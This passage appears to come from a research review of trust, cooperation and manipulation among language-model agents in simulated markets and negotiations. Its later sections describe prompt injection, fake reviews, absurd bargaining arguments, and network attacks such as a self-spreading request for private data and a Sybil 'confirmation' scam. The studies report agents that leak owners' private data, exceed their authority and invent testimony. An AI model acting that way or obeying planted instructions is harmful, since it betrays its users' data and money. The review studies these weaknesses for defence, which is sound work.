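*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared eight sets of rules in a market where the share of cheats kept growing. The market began with 18 traders, all run by DeepSeek-V3 and instructed to care only about their own utility. Each trader produced one of three goods. Making a unit lowered its utility by 1, and consuming a unit of either of the other two goods raised it by 3. A trader that made two units and swapped them for one unit of each of the other goods therefore gained 4 overall. A trader that received an offer could accept it, refuse it, or take the goods and send nothing back.

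After round 50, Ng and Shen added four cheats that always defected. They added four more after round 100 and eight after round 150, bringing the total to 16 of the 34 agents, or 47 per cent. The table shows the average utility of an honest trader, added up over the rounds.

| Rule | Rounds 1–50, no cheats | Rounds 151–200, 47% cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
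| Cutting and forming links | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Regulator that fines and suspends | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation score | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints to a judge | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Communication alone did fairly well because traders kept meeting the same neighbours and could see how often each had defected against them. They had much more information than the models in *CoopEval* that played once with no rule.

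Much of the ranking was already in place before any cheat arrived. Costly sanctions let a trader give up 1 unit of utility to take 3 from another. Ng and Shen attribute the sanctions' failure to free-riding, since the trader that punishes a cheat bears the whole loss while everybody benefits. But if nobody had punished anyone, the market should have resembled the one with communication only. Honest traders instead earned about 40 per cent less than in that market over the first 50 rounds, so they may have been wasting utility on punishing each other.

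Ng and Shen next gave the cheats in the mediated market their own language model, told it to reduce honest traders' utility, and revised its instructions several times to strengthen the attack. The cheats still defected in every trade, but they could now choose what to say. The most damaging version spread suspicion between honest partners and flooded them with bad offers. It cut honest traders' total utility by 13.3 per cent, to 1,350, but the market kept working.

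These results come from one model and one run per condition. The first version of the attack appeared to raise honest traders' utility by 14 per cent, which suggests that chance could account for differences of that size. Mediation's lead over communication is about twice as large, but the 7 per cent gap between communication and contracts could easily be noise. Ng and Shen ran the strongest attack only against mediation, so their results don't show that it resists such attacks better than the other rules do. They also didn't test cheats that deliver for a while to build up trust.

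### Why contracts did well in one study and badly in the other

Contracts had a clearer effect on the number of trades than on utility. Traders completed 2,717 trades under contracts, 8,330 under mediation and 12,563 with communication alone. They proposed 4,817 contracts, rejected 723 of them and let another 725 expire unanswered. They broke 708 (21 per cent) of the 3,330 that came due.

In *CoopEval*, players could not break a contract, because the payments applied automatically once all of them had accepted it. In the market, an agent could break a contract and pay a penalty of 6, and no penalty would deter an agent programmed to always defect. Agents also had to propose, review and sign every contract, whereas to use a mediator they only had to decide to delegate.

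Contracts also had less room to help in the market. The models in *CoopEval* got almost nothing without a rule, so an agreement that produced cooperation helped them a lot. Honest traders in the market could already rely on neighbours that had treated them well, so a contract with such a neighbour added steps and the risk of a penalty but little protection.

A fifth game in *CoopEval*, the stag hunt, supports this explanation. Cooperation is already an equilibrium there, because each player does best by cooperating if its partner does. Each player scores 5 when both cooperate. The models averaged 4.3 under contracts and at least 4.7 under every other rule.

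Contracts may therefore suit large deals between strangers better than small, frequent deals between agents that know each other. When some traders in the market cheated, honest traders' utility rose slightly between the first and last 50 rounds under contracts but fell by 11 per cent with communication alone. By the end, it was slightly higher under contracts.

### What mediation assumes about the mediator

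The mediator in Ng and Shen's market was free to use, honest, and able to complete both sides of a swap at once. The traders also received instructions recommending it as their strongest tool against defection. A real mediator might have none of these advantages.

In the market for reports, a mediator that refunds the buyer when nothing arrives is worth as much to the buyer as a perfect check on the seller. The buyer should therefore pay the mediator at most 1.2 per attempted deal if 80 per cent of sellers are honest, and at most 0.3 if 95 per cent are.

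A dishonest mediator could keep both the payment and the report, so the buyer has to apply the trust threshold to the mediator instead of the seller. One busy mediator may be easier to judge than hundreds of sellers, because it has a longer record and more future income to lose. But a mediator that holds 100 payments can steal all of them at once.

The goods in the simulation were identical units, so the mediator could see whether each side had delivered what it promised. If agents traded market reports instead, the mediator could confirm that a file had arrived but might not know whether its contents were worth 10 or nothing.

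Someone also has to choose the mediator's rules. Ng and Shen's traders voted on them at the start, before any cheat had arrived. In a market where anyone can easily create new identities, a cheat could create enough of them to outvote everyone else, which is called a Sybil attack.

### What contracts leave out

Contracts have a similar problem with anything that nobody can verify. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* that this leaves a loss that rules cannot remove. A contract has to treat two situations alike if its terms can't distinguish them, so if the best action differs between them, the contract will get at least one wrong.

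When effort is hidden, two agents can both keep a contract and still gain less than they could have. Suppose a contract requires two agents to deliver reports to each other. A careful report costs 5 to make and is worth 10 to the partner, while a careless one costs 2 and is worth 5. Whatever the partner does, an agent saves 3 by being careless. Both therefore deliver careless reports and gain 3 each, when careful reports would have gained them 5 each. A larger penalty for failing to deliver makes no difference, since careless reports also count as delivery.

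In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang and colleagues prove that some loss remains under every rule they consider, but this follows almost directly from their assumption that each rule leaves some situations in which the best outcome isn't an equilibrium. They accept that the conclusion fails when a contract can cover everything that matters. The conference abstract also limits the claim to what a "common mechanism" can achieve.

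Repeated interaction can sometimes keep agents careful. If each agent discovers the quality of a report after using it, it can respond to a careless report by sending careless reports from then on, even if it could never prove the fault to a court. Carelessness then gains an agent 3 once and loses it 2 in every later round, so an agent does at least as well by working carefully if the chance of another round is at least 0.6.

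Huang and colleagues propose building prosocial agents, which care about others' payoffs as well as their own. Such an agent maximises its own payoff plus λ times everyone's combined payoff, where λ now measures its concern for the group. Writing a careful report instead of a careless one lowers an agent's own payoff by 3 but raises the combined payoff by 2, so an agent with λ above 1.5 writes careful reports without any enforcement.

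One study tested the idea on five models in a Prisoner's Dilemma with hidden effort. The table shows the percentage of games that reached the best joint outcome.

| | Told to be selfish | Neither instruction | Told to maximise the group's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0.0 | 9.2 | 99.5 |
| Unenforced agreement | 10.4 | 88.7 | 100.0 |
| Enforced contract | 38.9 | 87.3 | 99.9 |

Agents told to be selfish usually cooperated under an enforced contract where it could detect cooperation, but they often skimped on effort. Agents told to help the group did well with or without a contract. Agents given neither instruction did almost as well as the helpful ones once they had any agreement, even an unenforced one. For these models, much of the loss disappeared without an instruction to be prosocial, but an owner who wants a selfish agent can easily tell it to be selfish.

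Prosocial agents are also easy to exploit. In the original swap, an agent that delivers to a partner that withholds loses 5, but the partner gains 10, so their combined payoff rises by 5. An agent with λ above 1 would therefore keep delivering to a known cheat, and careful reports require a λ of 1.5. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single defector can make a prosocial group collapse. They suggest that agents could inspect each other's code for prosocial instructions before cooperating, but owners in an open system may not allow this.

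Cooperative agents might instead influence the others. *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng et al., 2026) reports that a single aligned agent can spread cooperative behaviour to unmodified agents through conversation alone. However, a cheating agent might influence them just as easily.

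## How well do language-model agents judge unreliable partners?

Rules can reward an agent for dealing with honest partners, but the agent still has to work out which partners are reliable, use that estimate to make sensible decisions, and reach a good joint result with other agents that make their own decisions. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that language models can often identify an unreliable partner but frequently make poor use of that information.

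### Identifying the reliable partner

*Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model can tell from its peers' past answers which of them to believe. The model answered a multiple-choice question after seeing how each of four peers, also language models, had answered that question and five earlier ones. In the hardest version, one peer was always right and the other three were always wrong.

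The table shows how often each model named the reliable peer. MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions. The ranges cover two versions of the test. A model that guessed would be right 25 per cent of the time.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98–100% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 90–92.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93% | 85–90% |
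| Qwen 3-4B, after training | 97–99% | 50–52.5% |
| Qwen 3-8B, after training | 82–87% | 40–42% |

The earlier questions came without the correct answers, so a model could judge its peers only by working out the answers itself. A buyer that can see whether its report arrived has an easier task. Having to work out the answers probably explains why the two small Qwen models did so much worse on GPQA, where the questions were often too hard for them. The GPQA test also had only 40 questions, so a score of 40 per cent is barely distinguishable from guessing.

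Models don't necessarily use a peer's record when they have it. Zhou and colleagues trained two other small models, Qwen 2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B, to answer questions with the help of one reliable and one unreliable peer. They then made the peer with the perfect record give wrong answers and the other give right ones. When the peers explained their reasoning, this switch changed the models' accuracy by no more than about 5 percentage points. The models apparently ignored the record and judged the new answers by how convincing they looked. When both peers were wrong, accuracy fell from around 85 per cent to between 20 and 49 per cent.

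Zhou and colleagues' remedy splits the task into two steps. The model first sees only the peers' history and names the most reliable one. It then receives its own summary of the history, the new question and the peers' answers. Training rewards the model for naming the right peer in the first step and for answering correctly in the second. When peers gave answers but no reasoning, Qwen 2.5-3B trained this way scored 81 per cent on mathematics problems and 89 per cent on coding problems, compared with 73 and 76 per cent after ordinary training. Giving both rewards in a single step lowered accuracy, because the model learned to pick the peer from clues in the new answers.

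Larger models benefited from the two steps without any training. On the hardest version of MMLU-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash scored 84 per cent when it saw only the peers' current answers and 98 per cent when it studied their history first.

But relying on a partner's record is dangerous if the partner changes. When the peer with the perfect record gave a wrong answer on GPQA, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell from 97.5 to 35 per cent, although it could answer 90 per cent of the questions correctly on its own. GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell only from 85 to 75 per cent. An opportunist that builds up a good record before cheating would do much more harm to an agent that behaved like Gemini than to one that behaved like GPT-5-mini.

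An agent that meets a stranger has no track record to judge it by, but it may know what the stranger stands to gain. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models take such incentives into account. In their mathematical model, a speaker gives some weight to the listener's payoff and the rest to its own, so a rational listener should discount a recommendation more when the speaker earns more from it and cares less about the listener. The researchers asked each language model to rate a speaker's trustworthiness, the speaker's incentive and the product the speaker recommended. They then compared the product rating with the rating a rational listener with the same view of the speaker would give.

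In short scenarios about finance, property and medicine, the correlation between the two ratings was 0.79 to 0.91 for large models without built-in step-by-step reasoning. Three reasoning models did worse, at 0.33 to 0.72. On 300 real sponsored segments from YouTube videos, the correlation was below 0.2 for every model. Adding a sentence that told the model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlation, but never above 0.32.

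The correlation was lower for long adverts than for short ones, which suggests that the extra detail distracted the language models. But long adverts also contain more information about the product, which a sensible viewer would use but the mathematical model ignores. The language models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do better, although the newer GPT-5.1 buyers in Erlei and Meub's markets also overlooked sellers' incentives.

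### Turning an estimate into a decision

In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested whether models rely on a partner to the right degree once they have evidence about it. They wrote 324 scenarios in 23 categories, such as resolving conflicting advice, delegating tasks and responding to alarms. In each scenario, a model makes three decisions in a row, for instance whether to delegate a job, check a partner's work, help the partner or take over. The instructions state all the costs and probabilities, so the researchers could calculate the best action for each decision.

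In one scenario, an agent must complete a small job of type X, then a job of type Y, then a large job of type X. It can delegate each job to a partner for free or pay for a backup that always succeeds. For each type of job, the partner has a 70 per cent chance of being strong, in which case it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Otherwise it is weak and succeeds 30 per cent of the time. A failure costs 4, 8 or 12, depending on the job, and the backup costs 1.8, 2.6 or 3.5. After the first job, a software update has a 40 per cent chance of resetting the partner's ability at type X, making it strong or weak with equal probability.

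The partner has a 72 per cent chance of completing the first job, so delegating it costs 1.12 on average, less than the backup. The result also gives the agent evidence about whether to delegate the last job. If the partner succeeds, it has a 73.5 per cent chance of completing the last job, even allowing for the update. Delegating that job then costs 3.18 on average, still less than the backup. If the partner fails, its chance of completing the last job is only 51 per cent. Delegating would then cost 5.88 on average, so the agent should pay for the backup.

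An agent that uses the backup for the first job gets no such evidence and should use the backup again for the last one. Its expected total cost is 7.54, while an agent that delegates the first job can expect 6.63. The difference, 0.91, is the regret of choosing the backup. In general, the regret of an action is

expected total cost after that action − expected total cost after the best action

assuming that the agent chooses well from then on. Of the 0.91, 0.68 is the extra cost of the first job, and 0.23 is the value of the information that the agent gave up.

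The table shows the results for seven models. Average regret is given as a percentage of the gap between the best and worst actions. The second-to-last column shows how often a model bought a test that wasn't worth its price, out of 32 opportunities. The last column shows how often it accepted a small extra cost to learn about a partner, out of 15 cases where that was the best choice.

| Model | All three decisions right | Average regret | Needless tests (of 32) | Paid to learn through work (of 15) |
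|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0.2% | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 3.7% | 26 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 1.2% | 5 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 3.0% | 13 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 6.7% | 29 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 8.0% | 21 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 5.2% | 14 | 3 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's score shows that a language model can make these decisions almost perfectly. At least 41 of DeepSeek's 72 failed scenarios and 49 of Qwen's 141 had nothing to do with trust. They failed because the scoring program couldn't read an answer, which ended the scenario and counted as a mistake.

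### Needless tests and missed lessons

Most of the models bought checks that cost more than they could be expected to save. In one of Chu and Huang's scenarios, an archive team can pay 0.30 to test a junior source of counterexamples, but the result would reduce the team's later losses by only 0.046 on average. Buying the test raises the expected total cost from 10.009 to 10.262. Six of the seven models bought it, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, which made the best choices after the source passed. Looking only at its later decisions would therefore miss the mistake.

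The seven models bought 108 needless tests. Of these, 61 could not have reduced later costs, because they would have made the model more certain about its partner without improving any decision. Some models also skipped tests that were worth buying, including Claude Haiku 4.5 in 8 of 42 cases and Qwen in 5.

Models that spent too much on tests often overlooked what they could learn from ordinary work. In one scenario, an agent has two advisers who each propose a route. Claude Sonnet 5 and Haiku both chose to reserve both routes, which costs 1.837 on average in the first round, compared with 1.860 for relying on one adviser. But relying on one adviser reveals whether that adviser was right, whereas reserving both routes reveals only whether at least one of them worked. The extra information improves later decisions enough to lower the expected total cost from 9.282 to 8.681.

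Chu and Huang used seven pairs of scenarios in which the agent could gain by learning about its partner, either through how it divided the work or by buying an audit. Sonnet bought the audit all seven times but never chose the more informative division of work. It was willing to pay for information when the instructions presented it as a check, but it seemed to overlook that delegating a job could provide the same information.

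Several models also helped the wrong partner. In an assembly task, the partner handling timing succeeded 69 per cent of the time and the partner handling compatibility succeeded 55 per cent of the time. Sonnet helped the weaker partner. This raised the success rate of the partner it helped by more than the alternative would have (22.5 percentage points compared with 15.75), but helping the stronger partner would have led to a lower total cost over the remaining jobs (12.4 compared with 14.3).

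### Why exact probabilities barely helped

These mistakes could have come from poor estimates of how reliable the partners were, so Chu and Huang repeated 24 of the scenarios and gave the models the exact probability of each partner being strong or weak, updated after every result. Of the 396 decisions they could compare directly across all seven models, 18 changed from wrong to right and 10 from right to wrong. Qwen seemed to improve the most, from 12 fully correct scenarios to 20, but mainly because it gave fewer unreadable answers.

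Most of the decisions were already right without the probabilities, which limited the room for improvement. Even with the probabilities, the models still had to work out how much each action would lose them over the remaining rounds, which may have been the harder part. Each model went through each scenario only once, so chance could explain some of the changes in both directions.

A separate test also shows that a model can respond to evidence and still choose badly. Chu and Huang wrote 36 pairs of histories that differed in the evidence about a partner. Sonnet was right about whether to change its decision in every pair, but it chose the best action in both histories in only 31. In one pair, the cheapest choice was to keep a basic contract after a partner succeeded and to switch to a performance contract after it failed. Sonnet and Gemini bought the performance contract after a success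 and a more protective guaranteed contract after a failure. They were right to be more cautious after the failure, but paid for too much protection in both cases.

Open systems are harder than these scenarios in two ways. Most of the partners here were fallible rather than hostile, and the instructions stated how often they failed. An agent in a real market must estimate those rates itself, possibly from evidence that a dishonest partner has arranged. On the other hand, the models had to work without tools, while a real agent could calculate the best action with a short program when the rules are this clear.

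### How trust forms and breaks

Agents may also get better at deciding how much to check a partner as they get to know it. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, studied this with a game in which four agents try to escape a room. Each agent knows the answer to one of four simple arithmetic puzzles, and together the answers form a password. An agent can spend one of its four coins to check another agent's puzzle. If an agent volunteers the right password, every surviving agent escapes and keeps its remaining coins. A wrong password kills the agent that volunteered it, and if nobody volunteers in a round, a random agent dies.

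Three of the agents ran on the model under test, and the fourth followed a script that made it right or wrong on a fixed schedule. Chen compared how often a model checked its teammates with and without memory of earlier games, and counted a larger drop in checks with memory as more trust. The table shows the average number of checks per game. The last column excludes the game in which the scripted agent failed.

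| Model | No memory of earlier games | Partner always right | Partner wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

With a reliable partner, the four larger models cut their checks by about 60 to 85 per cent. After a single early failure, Gemini 3.1 Pro went back to checking as much as it did with no memory, while Sonnet's total number of checks didn't rise.

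These totals include checks on the other copies of the same model. For each of the four larger models, the scripted partner accounted for less than a third of the fall in checks, judging by the share of checks aimed at it. Chen's measure therefore reflects trust in the whole team more than trust in one partner. It is also based on only five runs per model with a reliable partner and ten for each pattern of failures.

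Models also differed in which partners they checked. After the early failure, GPT-5.1 aimed 48 per cent of its checks at the partner that had failed, compared with 7 per cent when it had no memory. Opus and Sonnet aimed about a quarter of their checks at that partner with or without memory, so most of their checks still went to teammates that had never made a mistake.

Two failures close together damaged trust more than two failures far apart. Sonnet aimed 57 per cent of its later checks at its scripted partner when the partner had failed in the first two games, and 24 per cent when the partner had failed in the first and fifth. Chen sees this as a departure from simply counting evidence, because the spread-out failures included a more recent one. The departure isn't necessarily a mistake, because failures in a row are a stronger sign that a partner has changed.

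Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly reduced its checks and did worst. Its agents survived an average of 44 per cent of the time in games with an unreliable partner, compared with 84 per cent for GPT-5.1. Almost all of Gemini's deaths (99 per cent) happened because nobody volunteered a password. The game's rules made hesitation deadly, so excessive checking would do less harm where an agent could safely wait. GPT-5.1's readiness to act also had a drawback, since 32 per cent of its deaths came from volunteering a wrong password.

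### Turning good judgements into agreements

An agent may judge everyone correctly and still fail, because a good result depends on what others do. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) studied negotiations between five parties over projects such as a permit for freight hubs. A deal had to settle five issues and passed if at least four parties accepted it. Each party had a private score for every possible deal and a minimum it would receive if the negotiation failed. One party was a saboteur that secretly wanted no deal.

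Sarker and colleagues had the same five parties negotiate 20 times. After each negotiation, the parties gave each other private trust scores from 0 to 1, and they carried only these scores into the next one. The researchers compared three ways of producing the scores. In the first, the model counted examples of good and bad conduct, and a program turned the counts into a score with Jøsang and Ismail's beta formula, giving older examples less weight. In the second, the model filled in a fixed scoring sheet, and in the third, it used its own criteria.

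By the fifth negotiation, honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in 82.5 to 100 per cent of assessments. Over all 20 negotiations, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with its own criteria and Grok 4.1 Fast did best with the scoring sheet. The beta formula came second for both models, but only it identified the saboteur at least 89 per cent of the time in every version of this main test. This made it the safest choice for an owner that didn't know which method suited its model.

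The model sometimes misjudged partners because of its own criteria. Some honest agents were instructed to bargain hard. Hard bargainers run by Grok gave the saboteur an average score of 0.56, compared with 0.31 from the other honest agents. Sarker and colleagues suggest that the hard bargainers may have mistaken the saboteur's constant refusals for reliability.

Identifying the saboteur helped little by itself. The table shows the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal when agents used their own criteria. Agents with guidance also received instructions on how to use the scores when proposing deals and voting.

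| | No trust scores | Scores only | Scores and guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, two hard bargainers | 41.5% | 46.5% | 53.5% |
| Grok, one hard bargainer | 45.5% | 45.0% | 68.5% |
| Gemini, two hard bargainers | 47.0% | 47.0% | 47.0% |
| Gemini, one hard bargainer | 36.5% | 48.5% | 52.5% |

Scores without guidance did not produce a statistically significant improvement for either model, whichever method generated the scores. With both scores and guidance, Grok's agreement rate was up to 23 percentage points higher than without scores. The guidance helped only when the scores were accurate. Fixing every score at 0.5 lowered agreement in three of the four cases, and random scores made no significant difference.

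Sarker and colleagues also gave Grok agents guidance, along with the scores that other Grok agents had formed without guidance. With one hard bargainer, this raised agreement by 16.5 to 30.5 points. The agents already had the information they needed before the guidance, and Sarker and colleagues call the loss from not using that information the trust-agreement gap.

The voting rule explains much of this loss. Every negotiation had at least one deal that all four honest parties could profitably accept. A deal needed four votes, so it could pass without the saboteur only if all four honest parties accepted it. Once an agent knew that the saboteur would vote no, it should have realised that its own refusal would block the deal. With two hard bargainers, around 90 per cent of Gemini's failed negotiations and up to 48 per cent of Grok's included a deal that failed because one hard bargainer rejected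 it along with the saboteur. In these cases, the hard bargainer recognised only 0.8 per cent of the time that its vote was decisive.

Some of these refusals occurred because the hard bargainers were instructed to reject deals only slightly better than nothing. Newer models also had much less trouble. DeepSeek V4 Flash reached agreement in 94.5 per cent of negotiations without any trust scores, so better use of trust could hardly have raised its total.

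### When better information leads to better results

These studies seem to conflict on whether a better estimate of a partner's reliability improves the outcome. It did in Zhou and colleagues' test, because an agent that knew which peer was reliable could copy that peer's answer. It made little difference in Chu and Huang's scenarios, where the agent still had to compare costs over several steps, or in the negotiations, where it had to consider how everyone else would vote.

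The studies by Chen and by Chu and Huang also give different impressions of how much models check. The larger models in Chen's game learned to check a proven team much less, while six of Chu and Huang's seven models bought needless tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cut its checks by more than half in the game, but the later Sonnet 5 bought 29 of the 32 needless tests. One likely reason is that Chen's models had already seen their teammates succeed, while Chu and Huang's had to decide whether to test before they had worked with anyone. Chen also compared each model only with itself, so a fall in checks shows that a model responded to its partners' record, but not that it ended up checking the right amount.

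Instructions can help a model use the information it has, but the effect depends on the model. A sentence about incentives made the models in Wu and colleagues' study somewhat more sensitive to advertisers' motives, and guidance on trust scores helped Grok much more than Gemini. Gemini hard bargainers ignored or overrode their trust scores in 74 to 94 per cent of the cases where they cast the deciding vote against an acceptable deal, compared with 10 to 16 per cent for Grok.

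## What happens when a partner manipulates the agent, and what limits the damage?

In most older trust models, a partner can influence an agent only by changing the agent's evidence. A delivery or a witness report changes a number, but the partner can't change the rule that turns this number into a decision. A language-model agent has no such barrier, because its owner's instructions, its record of past deals and the partner's latest message all reach the model as text, and the model uses all of it to choose its next step.

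A seller's message can provide evidence, such as a claim that a market report covers 40 countries, which may be true or false, but it can also act as an instruction. In an attack called prompt injection, someone plants text that looks like a command from the agent's owner or operator, and the model may obey it. A message can also persuade the agent, for example through false urgency or claims about what other buyers have done.

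A buyer that obeys a planted instruction can lose more than the payment of 6 it would lose by believing a lie about delivery. It might pay for ten reports, empty its account or hand over its owner's private data.

### Manipulation in a simulated marketplace

Microsoft Research tested language models against both kinds of message in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulation with 100 customers and 300 businesses, all represented by agents. A customer's agent searched for a restaurant or a home-improvement contractor, exchanged messages with businesses and paid for one of their offers. The purchase had value only if it included everything the customer had asked for.

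Some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. The milder tactics were fake awards, fake reviews and frightening claims about competitors. The more aggressive tactics were two prompt injections, one basic and one stronger.

| Customer's model | Fake awards, reviews or warnings | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
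| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | The stronger version diverted some restaurant payments |
| GPT-4o | Some payments diverted | Up to all payments diverted |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | Fake awards and reviews diverted payments | Up to all payments diverted |

A seventh model, Qwen3-14B, paid manipulative businesses very little, but only because it seldom managed to pay anyone.

A business could also win customers by replying first, without deceiving them. Customers' agents accepted the first offer they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the market. According to Microsoft Research's own summary of *Magentic Marketplace*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 93 per cent of cases in one test, although it had resisted every manipulative description, so even an agent that is very hard to deceive can be easily exploited.

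Agents also did worse when they had more businesses to choose from. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the customers' total benefit fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. A cheat with many accounts might cause similar harm by filling the search results with useless offers, although the experiment didn't test this.

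These scores are for 2025 models in a market where nobody learned from earlier purchases. A real buyer could stop using a restaurant that had lied about its awards. Repeated purchases might therefore limit the milder tactics, but they would help less against an instruction that empties an account on the first visit.

### Newer models and stranger arguments

A model that resists five known tactics may still fail against an unfamiliar one. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026) looked for tactics people would be unlikely to think of. They had a language model turn 2,500 Wikipedia articles, on subjects as remote from trade as climate science and neural networks, into about 30,000 bargaining strategies. Many relied on absurd claims, such as an invented treaty or technical fault that supposedly limited the price.

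They tested the strategies in a market with one buyer and one seller of coffee beans. Each bean was worth 4 to the seller and 8 to the buyer, so both gained at any price in between. When GPT-5.1 played both sides for 1,000 rounds without special strategies, neither side ever took a loss. When the buyer used the generated strategies, some GPT-5.1 sellers accepted less than 4 per bean, which was worse than refusing to sell. Huang, Payne and colleagues mention a similar pattern in GPT-5.4.

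They suspect that safety training concentrates on tricks that work on people and leaves models exposed to tricks that few people would fall for. This explanation is plausible but untested. They also cite an AI agent that ran a vending machine. Journalists from the Wall Street Journal persuaded it to give away snacks, partly by showing it forged documents.

Some agents give in even when their partner doesn't try to trick them. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, warn that a friendly, helpful model may reveal its user's private information without being asked and concede as soon as the other side resists. In Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, which tests how well agents negotiate for their users, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash almost always completed the task but often settled for much less than they could have obtained. A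 user who checks only whether the agent reached a deal would miss this loss.

### From single encounters to networks

An agent in an open system also receives messages from agents that have themselves been manipulated. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on an internal platform where more than 100 agents had been posting, trading and sending messages for weeks. Each agent acted for a person and could access some of that person's private data.

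In one test, an agent received a single message with instructions to send back private data and pass the request on. The request reached all six agents in the test group, and all complied. It then circulated for more than twelve minutes and used over 100 model calls, which the agents' owners paid for. It stopped only when the agents reached their action limit.

In another test, the attacker got one agent to post a false accusation against a second agent and nudged a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents. Some of these agents made up experiences to match what others had written, though they had no interest in the outcome. This case is difficult for the methods of judging witnesses described earlier, because they mostly assume that a false report comes from a liar or from a witness with different standards.

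Checking a claim with others could also make an agent more vulnerable. In a small Sybil attack, three accounts run by the attacker contacted an agent about the same fictitious audit, and each named the other two as people who could confirm it. Many agents that received such messages asked for confirmation, got it from the attacker and disclosed private information. Some agents refused, and one noted that agreement among several accounts is not a credential.

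The attacker could also stay hidden by using another agent. It asked one agent to welcome a second to the platform and report back on the second agent's set-up. The first agent rewrote the request as a friendly questionnaire, and within five messages the second had disclosed its owner's medical schedule and emergency contact. The second agent could not see who had started the conversation.

Huang, Payne and colleagues present the network tests as evidence that even leading models struggle once many agents interact. The comparison with the marketplace is loose because the attacks and the mix of models were different. The platform's agents ran on GPT-4o, one of the weakest models in the marketplace, and on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-class models, but not on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most resistant. Huang, Payne and colleagues also write that the circulating message passed through more than 100 agents,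 but the number in the original account is six. The tests do show that a network gives an attacker routes that don't exist between two agents, so a good score in single encounters is not enough to show that an agent is safe in a network.

Agents can also spread caution through a network. One agent's post about protecting privacy became popular, and other agents later repeated its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before. But only a few agents developed such habits, and an attacker could presumably spread bad advice in the same way.

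### When reports and actions are both corrupted

*Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) measured how false reports affect a group that wants to cooperate. It used the stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is worthwhile if enough others cooperate too. In the main version, five agents running on the same model took turns choosing whether to join a hunt. An agent that joined scored 4 if at least three agents joined and 0 otherwise, while an agent that stayed out always scored 2. An agent should therefore join if it sees at least an even chance that two or more others will.

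The researchers corrupted one to four of the five agents. After a corrupted agent chose, a program reversed its choice and had the same model write a reason for the reversed choice. The other agents saw only the reversed version, and nobody told them that any agent was corrupted. The reversed choice also counted in the hunt.

Across seven models, the group succeeded 97.2 per cent of the time with one corrupted agent and 12.3 per cent with four. Most of this drop comes from the program reversing agents' choices rather than from a loss of trust. If all five agents choose to join and the program reverses four of those choices, only one agent joins and the hunt fails. If the agents' original choices had counted, the group would have succeeded 77.8 per cent of the time with four corrupted agents.

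The honest agents were about 50 percentage points more likely to join when all the earlier reports they could see were "join" than when none were. A simple rule that compared the share of "join" reports with the break-even point matched 83 per cent of their choices.

Honest agents still joined too often. With three corrupted agents, an honest agent earned an average of 1.70 per turn, and with four it earned 1.44, although staying out would have earned it 2 every time. The games lasted at most four rounds, which left little time to notice the problem. Since the program always changed the report and the action together, the experiment can't separate the harm caused by false messages from the harm caused by bad actions. Liu and colleagues say separating them would require corrupting the messages alone.

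### Does more trust mean more exposure?

If agents are so easy to influence, trusting a partner more might be dangerous even when it helps them cooperate. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that greater trust makes agents more successful but also leads them to share too much information and exceed their authority.

In their experiment, one agent held sensitive information and another asked it for help with a task. For example, a project manager might need the total cost of a team's salaries but not each person's pay. The researchers set the first agent's trust in the second to low, medium or high, and ran 1,488 conversations across 19 scenarios. The table shows how often the first agent shared more than the task required when the researchers connected the agents with AgentScope, one of three programs they used.

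| Model | Low trust | Medium trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

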